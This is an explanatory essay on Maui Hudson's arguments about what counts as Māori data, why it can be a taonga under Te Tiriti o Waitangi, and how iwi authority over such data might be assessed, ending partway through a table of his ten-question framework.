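# Maui Hudson on what counts as Māori data and why Māori should govern it

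## Who Maui Hudson is and what counts as Māori data

Maui Hudson is a New Zealand researcher who works on the ethics of research with Indigenous peoples and on who should control the resulting data. He is Māori, with ties to Whakatōhea, Ngāruahine and Te Māhurehure. The University of Waikato's profile page, *Maui Hudson*, lists him as a professor and director of its Te Kotahi Research Institute. In 2010 he and four colleagues wrote *Te Ara Tika*, a set of guidelines on Māori research ethics. According to a REACT Congress biography, he also co-wrote guidelines on genomic research and biobanking with Māori. He is a founding member of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, and of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, its international counterpart. According to Local Contexts' *Maui Hudson* page, he was also a founding member of that organisation's council and is its strategic advisor.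 Local Contexts makes digital labels that Indigenous communities can use to show where material came from and how others should treat it.

Hudson argues that data about Māori people, lands, language and resources can be a taonga, a treasured thing, and that the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown therefore protects it. Anyone applying that argument to a dataset they hold first has to determine whether it is Māori data. Hudson has defined the term several times, alone, with co-authors and through the network, and the definitions differ slightly.

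### The Treaty and the Tribunal

Te Tiriti o Waitangi ("the Treaty") is the Māori text of the 1840 agreement. New Zealand has no formal constitution, and Kukutai, a demographer who served with Hudson on the network's working group, notes that people regard the Treaty as the country's founding document (2024). Katharina Ruckstuhl of the University of Otago points out in the NYU Journal of Intellectual Property & Entertainment Law that the Crown signed it with some iwi (tribes or nations) but not all. Whakatōhea was one of the iwi that signed.

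The passage relevant to data promises Māori tino rangatiratanga over their lands, their villages and all their taonga. In his conference slides, *Māori Data Sovereignty*, Hudson (2018) gives the English as "chiefly authority" over "all things precious". A taonga can be tangible or intangible, so the word can cover much more than carvings and heirlooms.

Māori who believe that the Crown has breached the principles of the Treaty can take a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission of inquiry that Parliament created in 1975. The Tribunal investigates claims and makes recommendations. It has reported on the Māori language, on the allocation of radio frequencies and, in 2011, on a claim about native plants and animals and Māori knowledge, numbered Wai 262. Hudson, Farrar and McLean (2016) write in a chapter of *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* that claims over the radio spectrum led the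 Crown to reserve space for Māori radio stations, but that the Crown had yet to respond to the Wai 262 report five years after it came out.

### Why the question came up around 2015

In the mid-2010s the New Zealand government was linking its agencies' records on people. Statistics New Zealand had built the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), a research database that links people's census answers with their tax, benefit, schooling, health, justice and migration records over time. In *Data sovereignty for indigenous peoples*, the opening chapter of the same 2016 book, Kukutai and Taylor describe the IDI as preparation for a census drawn entirely from administrative records. The IDI holds no names, but other linking projects kept identities because agencies wanted to use them for "targeted" interventions.

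Researchers who want to use the IDI have to pass five tests. They must be trustworthy, their project must have a statistical purpose and serve the public interest, the setting must be secure, the data must limit the risk of disclosure, and the results must not identify anyone. These are serious protections for individuals, but none of them covers whether a group, such as an iwi, agrees to what a researcher wants to find out about it.

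At the same time, officials and researchers were pressing for open data. *The State of Open Data* quotes the Open Data Charter's definition of this as data free for reuse "by anyone, anytime, anywhere". The government-backed New Zealand Data Futures Forum suggested that institutions should focus more on managing how data is used and less on who owns it. This was awkward timing for iwi, who had barely begun to say what they owned.

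Iwi also wanted data for themselves. The Whakatōhea Māori Trust Board, which Hudson, Farrar and McLean use as their case study, ran a doctors' clinic, social services, an education unit, farms and a stake in a large marine farm. About 90 per cent of the iwi's people lived outside its traditional lands. The government held a lot of information about them, but the ethnicity records varied in quality and many datasets had no field for iwi. The complaint was therefore both that other people used data about Māori without asking Māori collectively and that iwi could not get the same data to plan their own services.

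In July 2015, researchers, Indigenous organisations and officials from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States met in Canberra for a workshop on data sovereignty for Indigenous peoples. Hudson, Farrar and colleagues (2015) presented Whakatōhea's position there in *Tribal Data Sovereignty*. The Māori participants left with the idea of forming a network, which became Te Mana Raraunga. According to its own account, people at a meeting at Hopuhopu agreed to form the network on 19 October 2015, and its charter was approved at a second meeting in Auckland on 5 April 2016. Hudson covered Indigenous knowledge and genetic data in the working group. The network is still active, and its members met in 2025 to plan its next decade.

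### How the definition changed

Data sovereignty usually means that data is subject to the laws of the country where it is stored. Indigenous data sovereignty instead ties data to the nation it came from, wherever it is stored. Applying this to Māori data requires a definition, so that people can identify which data came from, or belongs with, Māori.

The Te Mana Raraunga network first defined Māori data in its charter, as data that Māori produce or data "about Māori and the environments we have relationships with". It gave three examples: data from organisations and businesses, data that describes or compares Māori collectives, and data about te ao Māori (the Māori world) that emerges from research.

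Seven months later Hudson (2016), in *Māori Data Sovereignty in an Open Data Environment*, a talk given in Hastings, turned the examples into three kinds of data and put a set of initials beside each:

- data from Māori, that is, from Māori organisations and businesses: "OCAP"
- data about Māori, for describing or comparing Māori collectives: "oCA"
- data about Māori resources, which emerges from research on them: "oCA"

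OCAP comes from First Nations in Canada and stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Ownership means that a community owns its cultural knowledge and data collectively. Control covers every stage of research and information management. Access is the right to obtain data that others hold about the community, and to decide who sees the data the community itself holds. Possession means physically keeping the data, which makes the other three easier to enforce. First Nations came to want possession after others had misused their data.

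Hudson does not explain the small "o" in his slides. It seems to mark a weaker claim to ownership, and the missing "P" suggests no claim to hold the data physically. His other labels fit that reading. He gives data from Māori a cultural or commercial "significance", data about Māori a "relevance", and data about Māori resources an "interest". On this reading, a Māori company would own and hold its accounts outright, while a ministry could keep its benefit statistics, but Māori would have a say in their use and a right to see them.

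Hudson, Anderson and colleagues dropped the initials in *He Matapihi ki te Mana Raraunga*, a chapter written in 2017, and returned to the charter's wording almost unchanged. They added that collective interests exist at more than one level, so an iwi may have a claim within its own boundaries while Māori also have one together. In his 2018 slides, Hudson kept the three kinds but sorted them by who generated the data. Māori generate data from Māori, others generate data about Māori, and either may generate data about Māori resources. This is easier to apply than the initials because the holder of a dataset usually knows who made it. However, the first two kinds can overlap, since an iwi that surveys its own members collects answers that are both from Māori and about them.

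The most widely circulated definition comes from the Te Mana Raraunga network. Its *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (October 2018) defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information or knowledge about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. The main addition is "digitisable", which extends the definition to handwritten land court minutes, or a chant an elder knows by heart, before anyone has scanned or recorded them. This is also the first version to name language. A looser version in the *Frequently Asked Questions* on the network's website includes government agencies among the sources of Māori data.

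Government bodies have adopted or broadened the definition. The Tertiary Education Commission's *The principles of Māori data sovereignty* repeats the 2018 wording for universities and other providers. The *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024) of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) defines Māori data more broadly, as anything "about, from or of interest to Māori", and includes physical, built and digital environments as well as the natural world. The ministry drew on work by Te Kāhui Raraunga, the data working group of a national forum of iwi leaders, so the broader definition did not come solely from officials.

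### Four datasets

The differences are easier to see in four examples: an iwi's membership register, hospital records with an ethnicity field, the genome sequence of mānuka (a native shrub best known abroad for its honey), and national road traffic counts.

Hudson, Farrar and McLean sort the data that matters to Whakatōhea into three tiers. The iwi claims exclusive rights over culturally or commercially sensitive data, such as Indigenous knowledge, client records and the genetic data of its members and of native plants. It claims shared rights over data that helps to fund or improve services for its people, including central government's administrative records. It also claims shared interests in research outputs, agency reports and commercial activities, and wants the chance to benefit from them. The table applies these tiers and the definitions to the four cases. The placements follow from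 the wording, and some are arguable.

| Dataset | Kind, after Hudson | Māori data for Te Mana Raraunga in 2018? | Māori data for MFAT in 2024? | Tier, after Hudson, Farrar and McLean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwi membership register | From Māori, and about them | Yes | Yes | Exclusive rights |
| Hospital records with an ethnicity field | About Māori | Yes, at least for Māori patients | Yes | Shared rights |
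| Mānuka genome sequence | About Māori resources | Yes | Yes | Exclusive rights |
| National road-traffic counts | No clear fit | Doubtful | Probably, as data on a built environment | A shared interest at most |

Nobody is likely to dispute that an iwi's register of its own members is Māori data. Whakatōhea's had about 13,500 people on it, judging by the membership Hudson (2017) reports in *Te Ahi Kā Roa*. It is less clear what the register entitles the iwi to. Hudson, Farrar and McLean ask whether a person who agrees to join the tribal database has also agreed to let the iwi see the government's records on them. They leave that open, and it is hard to see how a definition of Māori data could settle it.

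The ethnicity field in the hospital records lets an analyst pick out the Māori patients and compare them with everyone else, which is the use the charter describes. Without that field, some of the records would still be about Māori, but nobody could tell which ones. The checklist in Te Mana Raraunga's *Māori Data Audit Tool* (2016) therefore has separate questions on whether a dataset records ethnicity and whether it records iwi affiliation. A hospital that records only ethnicity may owe something to Māori as a whole, but Whakatōhea could not find its own people in the file. The definition also leaves unclear how much of the hospital's data counts as Māori data. It seems sensible to include the Māori patients' records and any table that compares them with other patients, but not every row in the hospital's system.

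The rights also depend on who holds the records. If the patient goes to Whakatōhea's own clinic, the client file falls under exclusive rights, but once the clinic reports the visit to a government funder, that report falls under shared rights.

Hudson's own texts are inconsistent about how to classify the genome sequence. In the November 2016 slides, research data about Māori resources gets the weaker "oCA". In the chapter he co-wrote the same year, the genetic data of native plants is in the top tier, alongside Indigenous knowledge. Perhaps this is because the chapter sets out one iwi's claims, while the slides describe Māori data in general. But mānuka grows all over the country, so if Whakatōhea has exclusive rights in the mānuka genome, other iwi presumably do too, and then the rights are not exclusive in any ordinary sense. The claim makes more sense for a sample taken from a particular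 iwi's land than for the species.

Roadside counters record vehicles and not the people in them, so traffic counts are not about Māori in the way that hospital records are. They could only come in through "environments". The network grounds its claims in relationships with "land, water and the natural world", and a tally of trucks on a motorway is a long way from that, though a count on a road through a burial ground might not be. MFAT's wording, with its built environments and its "of interest to", lets them in fairly easily. (MFAT wrote it for its own holdings, which are mostly about foreign policy and trade, so this tests the words and not the ministry's practice.)

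### Is everything Māori data?

The traffic counts raise the worry that the label is too broad. Māori live, work, drive and pay tax all over New Zealand, so nearly every national dataset contains some information about them or about places they care for. A label that fits nearly every dataset doesn't help an official decide which ones to handle differently. The phrase "of interest to Māori" makes this worse, because the official is trying to find out whether Māori have an interest in a dataset.

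This breadth is alarming because Te Mana Raraunga's 2018 text attaches strong rights to all Māori data. The network claims an inherent Māori right to control the data at every stage from creation to reuse, and wants it stored in New Zealand whenever possible. Māori can decide that some data should be open, but the text doesn't set out a weaker right for any category of Māori data. Such a strong right is hard to defend for vehicle tallies.

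Hudson's work addresses this problem by using the label "Māori data" to begin an inquiry into rights rather than to settle it. The tiers do this, and they predate the definition. Hudson and his Whakatōhea colleagues presented them in Canberra nine months before the network approved its charter. Kukutai and Taylor, summarising the later chapter, say that only culturally sensitive data might count as sovereign for iwi, with flexible or shared arrangements for the rest. For data that the Crown holds, the 2017 chapter cites a legal opinion by the firm Kahui Legal and suggests a similar sliding scale, on which the Crown's obligations grow with the strength of the Māori interest. At the bottom of the scale, Hudson and colleagues say, data might carry an open licence or go into the public domain. Traffic counts, for example, could then be Māori data and still be free for anyone to download.

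This addresses the fear that a broad definition gives Māori a veto over everything, but only if one accepts Hudson's graded scheme over the ungraded right in the principles of the network, which he helped to found.

An agency with thousands of datasets has to place each one on the scale, and the definition is still too vague to establish where to begin. The agency could reasonably start with datasets that have an ethnicity or iwi field, name a Māori site or describe a native species, and leave traffic counts until somebody asks about them, but Hudson does not offer such a rule of thumb in these texts.

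Still, the broad definition has some merit. MFAT defends it by arguing that iwi need all kinds of data to govern themselves and to flourish, and Whakatōhea's most pressing need in 2016 was access to data that already existed. An iwi planning a clinic might well want to know how many cars pass the site. A wide definition burdens other people very little if the claim is to see a dataset, but it needs much more justification if the claim is to decide who else may see it. For that, Hudson relies on how much the data matters to Māori, which is why the concept of taonga is relevant.

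## Why Hudson treats Māori data as a taonga under Te Tiriti

Hudson and five co-authors made the case for data as a taonga in their 2017 chapter. Hudson and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Te Tiriti guarantees Māori authority over their taonga.
2. A taonga can be intangible. The Waitangi Tribunal dealt with intangible things in its reports on the Māori language (1986), radio frequencies (1990) and Māori culture and identity (2011, on the Wai 262 claim).
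3. Those claims had a primary interest in mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge, including its methods and ways of seeing the world), and mātauranga Māori consists of data.
4. So data can be a taonga, if Māori treasure it and it is important to them.
5. The Crown must actively protect taonga, consult Māori about them, act as a partner and recognise Māori authority over them. It owes the same duties to data that is a taonga.

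The claim that taonga can be intangible has support outside the Tribunal. Ruckstuhl quotes a 2010 High Court judgment in which the judge counted language and knowledge as taonga. The judge described them as belonging to a descent group, with individuals holding them in trust for future generations.

The meaning of the guarantee is less clear, because the two texts of the Treaty differ. The Māori text promises chiefly authority over "taonga", while the English text promises possession of "other properties". A dataset that is a taonga could therefore be something Māori own or something they govern. Hudson leans towards governing. In the 2020 interview *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, he calls individual ownership of land or data "anathema to indigenous sensibilities".

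Hudson and colleagues accept that none of the three Tribunal claims was directly about data. To extend the argument to data, they rely on the Kahui Legal opinion, a 2016 memorandum written for the Independent Māori Statutory Board, which represents Māori interests to Auckland Council. The lawyers advised that the Tribunal had not yet considered whether Māori data is a taonga. They inferred two conditions from its reports: Māori must value and treasure a taonga, and it must be significant and important to them. Whether data meets those conditions would depend on the context, so the Crown's duties would follow a sliding scale. The opinion carries less weight than a ruling because it was advice to a client about how the Tribunal's reasoning might extend. Somebody also still has to show which data qualifies.

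### How much data is a taonga?

Hudson's collaborators and the network differ on whether all data is taonga. Te Kuru Dewes, one of the chapter's co-authors, interviewed Māori key informants for a student project in 2017. They thought that "all data is potential taonga", depending on its usefulness to the collective. They compared data to a tree, which can become firewood, a canoe or a carving. The charter of Te Mana Raraunga calls data "a living taonga" without conditions. A 2018 meeting of the network went furthest, and Hudson's slides from that year record its view as "All data are taonga".

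The meeting's position is less absolute than that line suggests, because it separated the intrinsic mana (standing or worth) that all data has from the extrinsic mana that data gains from a particular purpose. The second idea is close to the informants' tree. But if every dataset is a taonga from the start, the word is as broad as "Māori data", and the Crown owes at least some active protection to vehicle tallies. The view that data is a taonga only under certain conditions is easier to defend, and it is the only one that gives a data holder a reason to check whether a dataset qualifies.

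### The three-question test

Dewes drew three factors from the interviews, and Hudson and colleagues turned each into a question for cases where people dispute whether a dataset is a taonga. They call it the POU assessment, after the initials:

- **Provenance:** does the dataset come from a Māori source?
- **Opportunity:** could it support Māori aspirations for their people or their land?
- **Utility:** does it have multiple uses?

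The evidence behind the test is thin. Dewes ran the interviews as a pilot for a directed-study course, and the chapter does not give the number of informants. The provenance question has also changed between versions of the test, neither of which sets a threshold for passing. In the 2018 slides, Hudson asks whether the dataset comes from "a significant source", so the test could cover data that no Māori person or organisation produced.

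The table applies the test to the four datasets from the previous section. The answers depend on one interpretation of the questions, and Hudson might answer differently.

| Dataset | Māori source? | Significant source? | Supports Māori aspirations? | Multiple uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwi membership register | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital records with an ethnicity field | Partly | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
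| Mānuka genome sequence | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National road-traffic counts | No | Doubtful | Sometimes | Yes |

Opportunity and utility hardly separate the four cases, because most datasets worth keeping have more than one use. Even traffic counts could help an iwi plan its clinic. Provenance accounts for nearly all the difference, but "source" is ambiguous in the two middle cases. Māori patients supplied the facts in the hospital records, but hospital staff wrote them down. *Intellectual Property, Mātauranga Māori, and Māori Data* (Sterling, Riddle and colleagues, 2021), a review that Hudson co-wrote, lists mānuka among the taonga species, but a laboratory produced the sequence. The traffic counts get two yeses out of three, and without a pass mark it is unclear whether that is enough for them to be a taonga.

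None of the questions is about whether anybody treasures the data, which was one of Kahui Legal's two conditions. None is about sensitivity either, although Dewes's informants thought personal data was a taonga because it is so sensitive. (Hudson and colleagues consider sensitivity later, when they discuss how to manage the data.) On the informants' reasoning, there would be a strong case for treating the hospital records as a taonga, whoever wrote them down.

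The utility question favours data with many uses, so it can even give the wrong answer. A recording of a chant that belongs to one ceremony might matter enormously to an iwi but have only one proper use. The 2018 meeting also suggested dedicating data to specific purposes, which is hard to reconcile with favouring data that has many. The question could be defended on the grounds that Hudson and colleagues regard secondary use (use for a purpose other than the one the data was collected for) as the main problem, and other people will want to reuse data that has many uses. But then the question identifies data that is at risk, which is not necessarily a taonga.

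### From knowledge to data

The argument is weakest where it moves from knowledge to the data that records it. Even if mātauranga Māori is a taonga and consists of data, it does not follow that each piece of data is a taonga, any more than each nail in a carved meeting house is one. Much Māori data is also not mātauranga. A nurse who records a Māori patient's blood pressure, for example, is using a clinical method that does not draw on Māori knowledge. Dewes's informants seem to have seen this difficulty, since they described data as merely representing a source of information.

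The best reply comes from Aroha Te Pareake Mead, who has written with Hudson on gene editing. She argues that most Māori would regard a synthetic gene as still connected to the original by whakapapa (genealogy), because "a copy, like a mould, only exists because of an original". Sterling and colleagues quote her and take the same view of sequence data. They consider data from a taonga species to be a taonga, whether it covers a few genetic markers or a whole genome.

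This argument works well for the mānuka genome, because the data copy something that is already a taonga. It also works for an iwi register if the register records descent, because the Tribunal counts whakapapa as part of mātauranga. It is weaker for the hospital records, because the patients or their health would have to be the original taonga, and Hudson and colleagues do not argue for that. It does not support treating the traffic counts as a taonga.

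Even where there is an original, some things made from it may not share its status. The Tribunal's Wai 262 report distinguished taonga works from taonga-derived works. A taonga work is wholly an expression of mātauranga, invokes ancestral connections and has living kaitiaki (guardians). A taonga-derived work is inspired by mātauranga but has no direct ancestral link and no kaitiaki. The Tribunal had creative works in mind, but a similar distinction could separate a recorded genealogy from a table of regional averages that an analyst calculates from it, and would make Hudson's test more precise.

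### The Tribunal's 2021 report

The Tribunal addressed data directly in a claim about the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact between Pacific countries. The pact's e-commerce chapter has rules on cross-border data flows, local storage requirements and source code. The Waitangi Tribunal (2021) found that these rules posed significant risks to Māori interests and that the Crown had breached the Treaty principles of partnership and active protection.

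The Crown had relied on the pact's exceptions and exclusions to deal with the risk. It had also based its negotiating mandate on staying consistent with domestic policy and earlier agreements. The Tribunal called that position "largely reactive or passive" and judged it insufficient.

The Tribunal applied the word "taonga" to mātauranga Māori and found that the governance of the digital domain has important implications for the integrity of that knowledge. By this reasoning, the Crown can have duties when it negotiates the rules that cover a dataset, even if the dataset is not itself a taonga. According to Ruckstuhl, the Tribunal saw the Māori relationship to data as part of mātauranga but did not settle on a firm definition of Māori data.

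Taiuru (2025), in *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance*, credits the Tribunal with a definition that ends by calling Māori data a taonga. The rest of the definition matches the network's 2018 wording almost exactly, so the Tribunal may have been repeating someone else's position. The Tribunal's own summary covers only mātauranga. This summary supports Hudson on system-wide rules about where data can flow, but it does not settle whether a hospital's ethnicity file is a taonga.

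The Tribunal also seems to have become less willing to balance Māori interests against others. In 2011 it proposed weighing the kaitiaki relationship with a taonga species against the interests of researchers and patent holders, case by case. Depending on the balance, researchers might need consent or might only have to consult or disclose what they were doing. In 2021 it found that mātauranga is at the heart of Māori identity and so not "readily amenable" to balancing against trade objectives or the interests of other citizens. It added that Māori could not resolve the matter alone and that any compromise was for the two Treaty partners to discuss.

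Nigel Stirling, writing in *Farmers Weekly*, raised exporters' practical objection, asking whether farmers would lose out if trading partners responded to stronger protection for Māori data by opening their markets less. A delayed deal with the United Kingdom, for example, would give Australian mānuka exporters a head start. The Tribunal had already cited the UK agreement in principle, which was to include a chapter on Indigenous trade, as a sign of what New Zealand could achieve without freezing negotiations.

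### From a finding to a right

A finding of breach does not require the Crown to act, and in 2021 the Tribunal made no recommendation. It noted that the Crown's position had shifted significantly since the inquiry began in 2016 and that reviews were under way, and it declined the claimants' request to recommend suspending further e-commerce negotiations.

Wai 262 is not encouraging either. Six claimants lodged it in 1991, the Tribunal reported twenty years later, and Ruckstuhl dates the first government activity on its central issues to 2019. The Tribunal also gave the claimants less than they sought, finding that Māori have no proprietary rights in taonga species, although their relationship with those species deserves reasonable protection. Sterling and colleagues cite two critics of this outcome. David Williams argues that it allowed the Crown to say the Tribunal had rejected ownership.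 Fleur Adcock argues that it left Māori with "interests", which have moral weight, rather than "rights", which come with legal duties.

Parliament also used the word "interests" in the *Data and Statistics Act 2022* (New Zealand Legislation, 2022). One of the Act's purposes is to recognise the Crown's responsibility to give effect to Treaty principles by providing for "the interests of Māori". Those interests cover access to data and its use in research that furthers Māori well-being, and how officials collect, manage and use data. The Act also imposes duties on the Government Statistician. Unlike the Tribunal's findings, it is binding law. But the purpose clause does not mention taonga or tino rangatiratanga (chiefly authority), and it concerns official statistics and research, not all the data the Crown holds.

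The Associate Minister of Statistics, Meka Whaitiri, defended the Act against criticism from the Iwi Leaders Data Group. Waatea News' *Data bill not end of statistics partnership* (2022) reports Whaitiri saying that ministers had met the group several times over three years, that the 1975 law had not acknowledged iwi at all, and that iwi would get better data on housing and health. The political party Te Pāti Māori objected that the bill disregarded work the group had been designing with the Crown and "ignores our right to data sovereignty". It wanted a review within three years. Whaitiri's promise of better data does not answer this objection, which is about control. In his 2018 slides, Hudson asks for both data that iwi can use to govern and a part in governing the data.

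Policy has moved further than legislation, though unevenly. Ruckstuhl concludes that the public sector, at least, now accepts Māori data as a taonga, and cites government strategies, university policies and changes to how New Zealand negotiates trade agreements. MFAT describes Māori data governance as an important part of its work to honour Te Tiriti.

Taiuru's July 2025 slides show much patchier practice across government. Taiuru sent official information requests to 39 government bodies. Sixteen had no definition of Māori data, and 28 had no staff time allocated to it. Of the 24 with a data strategy or policy, 16 included Māori and Treaty rights. The government's AI strategy did not mention Te Tiriti. It is hard to see how the 16 bodies without a definition could be treating Māori data as a taonga.

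### Why Hudson does not rely on intellectual property law

In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, Hudson argues that Māori need a Treaty argument in addition to New Zealand's existing information laws because intellectual property law gives rights to an identifiable owner for a limited time, after which the material enters the public domain. Traditional songs and medicinal techniques often do not qualify for protection. A community can keep them secret, or share them among its members and risk exposing them to everyone. Meanwhile, a company can use them to develop a product that does qualify. Similarly, Hudson says nobody can patent the genomic data of a native plant, but a company can protect products derived from it.

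Sterling and colleagues went through the New Zealand statutes and found similar gaps:

- The Copyright Act 1994 protects original works and makes no reference to the Treaty or to traditional knowledge.
- The Patents Act 2013 set up a Māori advisory committee, but the Commissioner of Patents can ignore its advice, and applicants do not have to disclose that they drew on Māori knowledge.
- Plant variety rights cover a cultivated plant's physical characteristics and not the underlying genetic material, so they would not protect the mānuka sequence. (The government was still reviewing this law when the review came out.)
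- The criminal law on trade secrets covers only information with an actual or potential industrial or commercial use, which would be an awkward fit for an iwi's membership register.

Ruckstuhl, who is Ngāi Tahu, gives the example of a perfume the iwi makes from the resin of taramea, an alpine plant with which it has a legally recognised relationship. The trademark protects the brand name, "Mea". Copyright in journal articles about the plant belongs to the people who wrote them, even where the articles record cultural narratives. Privacy law doesn't give the iwi rights over this knowledge either. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga* points out that the Privacy Act 2020 has no provisions for the rights of groups.

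Some of these gaps are deliberate. Patents and copyrights expire so that other people can build on the work, and a collective right with no end date could keep material out of the public domain permanently. Sterling and colleagues also report industry's concern that tight control of genetic resources could discourage research that might lead to new cancer therapies. They cite the legal scholar Seamus Woods, who thinks reformed patent and plant variety laws could protect traditional knowledge without alienating researchers.

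Hudson expects little from global reform because developed countries benefit from the current rules. The joint review calls for changes to New Zealand's statutes, so Hudson is not against reforming intellectual property law. But even a reformed patent system would do little for hospital records, because nobody invented them.

### What the UN Declaration adds

The network's charter bases its claims on both the Treaty and the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007). Article 31 of the Declaration gives Indigenous peoples the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including "human and genetic resources". It also covers their intellectual property over that heritage and knowledge, and requires states to take effective measures to protect these rights.

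The Declaration supports Māori claims to the mānuka genome more directly than the Treaty argument does, because Māori do not have to show that data can be a taonga. They would still have to show that rights over a genetic resource extend to its sequence. The Declaration also applies to iwi whose chiefs never signed Te Tiriti. It is less useful for the hospital's administrative records, which are not on Article 31's list, so Māori would have to rely on the Declaration's general right to self-determination for those.

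The Declaration is no easier to enforce than a Tribunal finding. It is a General Assembly declaration, which states do not ratify, although Sterling and colleagues write that states which have "signed and ratified" it must bring their laws into line. Ruckstuhl more accurately describes its force as "moral" and notes that it leaves sovereignty with the state. Even so, governments and companies have adopted its ideas in their procedures, including the requirement for free, prior and informed consent. An agency seeking this consent for the mānuka genome has to work out which Māori to ask.

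## Who has authority over Māori data and how a request to use it is judged

An agency that wants Māori permission first needs to know whose rules apply to the data. According to the 2017 chapter by Hudson and colleagues, ordinary data sovereignty became a global issue as cloud computing grew and governments worried about foreign surveillance. Under that principle, if a New Zealand hospital keeps its patient files on servers in Sydney, Australian law applies to them. Under Indigenous data sovereignty, the files remain subject to the laws of the nation they came from.

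For Māori that nation may be an iwi, which makes the idea harder to apply. Moving the files to Auckland would put them under New Zealand law, which doesn't give iwi control over them. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, points out that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law. Storing Māori data in New Zealand, as the network wants, would therefore offer some protection from foreign governments but none from the Crown.

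### Sovereignty and governance

In 2018, Te Mana Raraunga defined Māori data sovereignty as the inherent rights and interests that Māori have in the collection, ownership and application of Māori data. It defined Māori data governance as the means by which Māori exercise those rights and control the data, including agreed principles and policies, organisations, legal tools and ways of holding people to account.

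An agency can set up a Māori advisory group without accepting that Māori have any authority. In early 2026, for example, Stats NZ was looking for members for the *Crown-Māori Statistical Design Forum*, which it hosts. The forum brings officials and iwi Māori members together to offer "advice and insights" on official statistics. It could become influential, but if officials can decline its advice, it does not give Māori control and so does not meet the network's definition of governance.

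A ministry could also fully accept the right and still change nothing, because nobody there has the job of answering when an iwi asks for its records. This is probably common, since most of the public bodies that Taiuru surveyed had allocated no staff time to Māori data.

*Data for Governance* (Hudson, Kukutai and Cormack, 2017), a presentation to policy officials, describes a progression from dependency through governance to sovereignty. It labels data from Māori "OCAP" (ownership, control, access and possession), but labels data about Māori and data about their resources only "A", for access. Eight months earlier, Hudson had labelled both of these last two types "oCA". The presentation also calls for a shift from sharing benefits to sharing power, in which Māori start with access and gain control, then possession, then ownership. The "A" may therefore describe what Māori had in 2017 rather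 than everything they were claiming.

### Data for governance and governance of data

Hudson often distinguishes "data for governance", which means iwi getting the data they need to run their affairs, from "governance of data", which means having a say over how other people use it. The distinction comes from a 2016 chapter by Diane Smith.

Whakatōhea wanted both data for governance and governance of data. In 2017 Hudson spoke as a member of its council while the iwi was negotiating a settlement with the Crown over historical grievances, including land confiscations. He said that access to data would underpin the iwi's development. One of his examples was Takiwa Iwi, a tool that maps where an iwi's members live and shows their occupations, incomes, qualifications and home ownership from the census, so that leaders can decide where to invest, which is a use of data for governance. The exclusive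 rights that Whakatōhea claims over client records and genetic data fall under governance of data.

Whakatōhea is asking the government to release more data about its people to the iwi and less to everyone else. These requests are consistent only if an iwi has a different standing from other applicants, which the Treaty argument is supposed to establish. Whakatōhea also holds health and social service records, so it has to look after its members' data itself as well as ask the Crown to do so.

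Access has improved since then. Kukutai describes Te Whata, a data platform for iwi run by Te Kāhui Raraunga, the iwi leaders' data trust. During the COVID-19 pandemic, iwi used it to see Māori vaccination rates and target outreach to particular neighbourhoods. Scoop's *Ngāti Apakura And Stats NZ Partner To Reconnect Whānau Through Data* describes a more recent agreement between Stats NZ and one iwi for a two-year programme. Stats NZ staff will help Ngāti Apakura survey its families, analyse the results and set up its own data governance. But most of the data on Te Whata still comes from government agencies, so iwi depend on them to keep supplying it.

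*Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data* (Hudson, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) turns the pairing into a list of twelve rights. Hudson drafted the paper, which has sixteen authors working in New Zealand, the United States and Canada.

| Data for governance | Governance of data |
|---|---|
| Self-determination: organise and control data around a collective identity | Govern: lead or share in decisions about access |
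| Reclaim: recover and keep data that reflects their identities and cultures | Define: decide how data represents them |
| Possess: bring data under their legal control, wherever it is | Privacy: protect the group from undue attention, if necessary by erasing data |
| Use: use data for their own purposes | Know: track where data is and who has used it |
| Consent: assess the risks and agree collectively | Association: have the data's origin recorded and credited |
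| Refuse: say no to certain uses | Benefit: share in what others gain from the data |

The paper groups some of the rights oddly. It describes data for governance as mainly about communities getting and using data themselves, yet it puts the rights to consent and refuse under that heading, and those are mostly about what other people do with the data. Someone checking a data-sharing agreement would do better to go through all twelve rights than to rely on the headings.

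The paper acknowledges that principles for Indigenous data "are not legally enforceable". It therefore sets out specific rights that Indigenous peoples could adopt in their own codes, or that parliaments could put into law. Until one of those happens, the rights are no easier to enforce than the principles. According to the paper, organisations would adopt the rights much as they would a consumer code, each considering which ones it can recognise. This is realistic, but it leaves the choice with the organisation that holds the data.

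### Ten questions and three levels of control

The procedure in the 2017 chapter is meant for secondary use of data. Hudson and colleagues reason that most people will have agreed to the original collection, but that linking, sharing or combining the data later without explicit permission can be misappropriation. For example, a parent who tells a hospital about a child's asthma has not agreed to that information being used in a study of the child's school attendance.

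In the July 2017 presentation, Hudson, Kukutai and Cormack set out four steps. The agency first uses the Māori Data Audit Tool to check whether it has Māori data. The tool covers ethnicity and iwi fields, and whether anyone could create further Māori or iwi datasets from the existing one. This matters when datasets are linked, because a hospital file with no iwi field can gain one from the census. (By 2019 Hudson was also presenting an eight-question version for reviewing data-sharing agreements, which covers whether an agreement recognises Treaty relationships and is specific about its purpose.) If the data is Māori data, the agency and its Māori partners apply the three-question taonga test. Data that passes is then assessed against ten further questions, which the chapter calls Te Mana o te Raraunga framework.

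| What the assessor looks at | Pair of concepts | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Tapu (restricted) and noa (unrestricted) | How sensitive is it? | How accessible should it be? |
| The use | Tika (correct) and pono (true to principle) | How does it add value to the community? | Will the community support it? |
| The use | Mauri (life force) and wairua (spirit) | How unique is the data? | Is the use in the spirit of the original one? |
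| The users | Whakapapa (genealogy) and pūkenga (expertise) | Do they already have a relationship with the data? | Can they use it in a culturally appropriate way? |
| The users | Kaitiaki (guardian) and wānanga (place of learning) | How will they prevent inappropriate use? | Does their institution have the infrastructure for appropriate use? |

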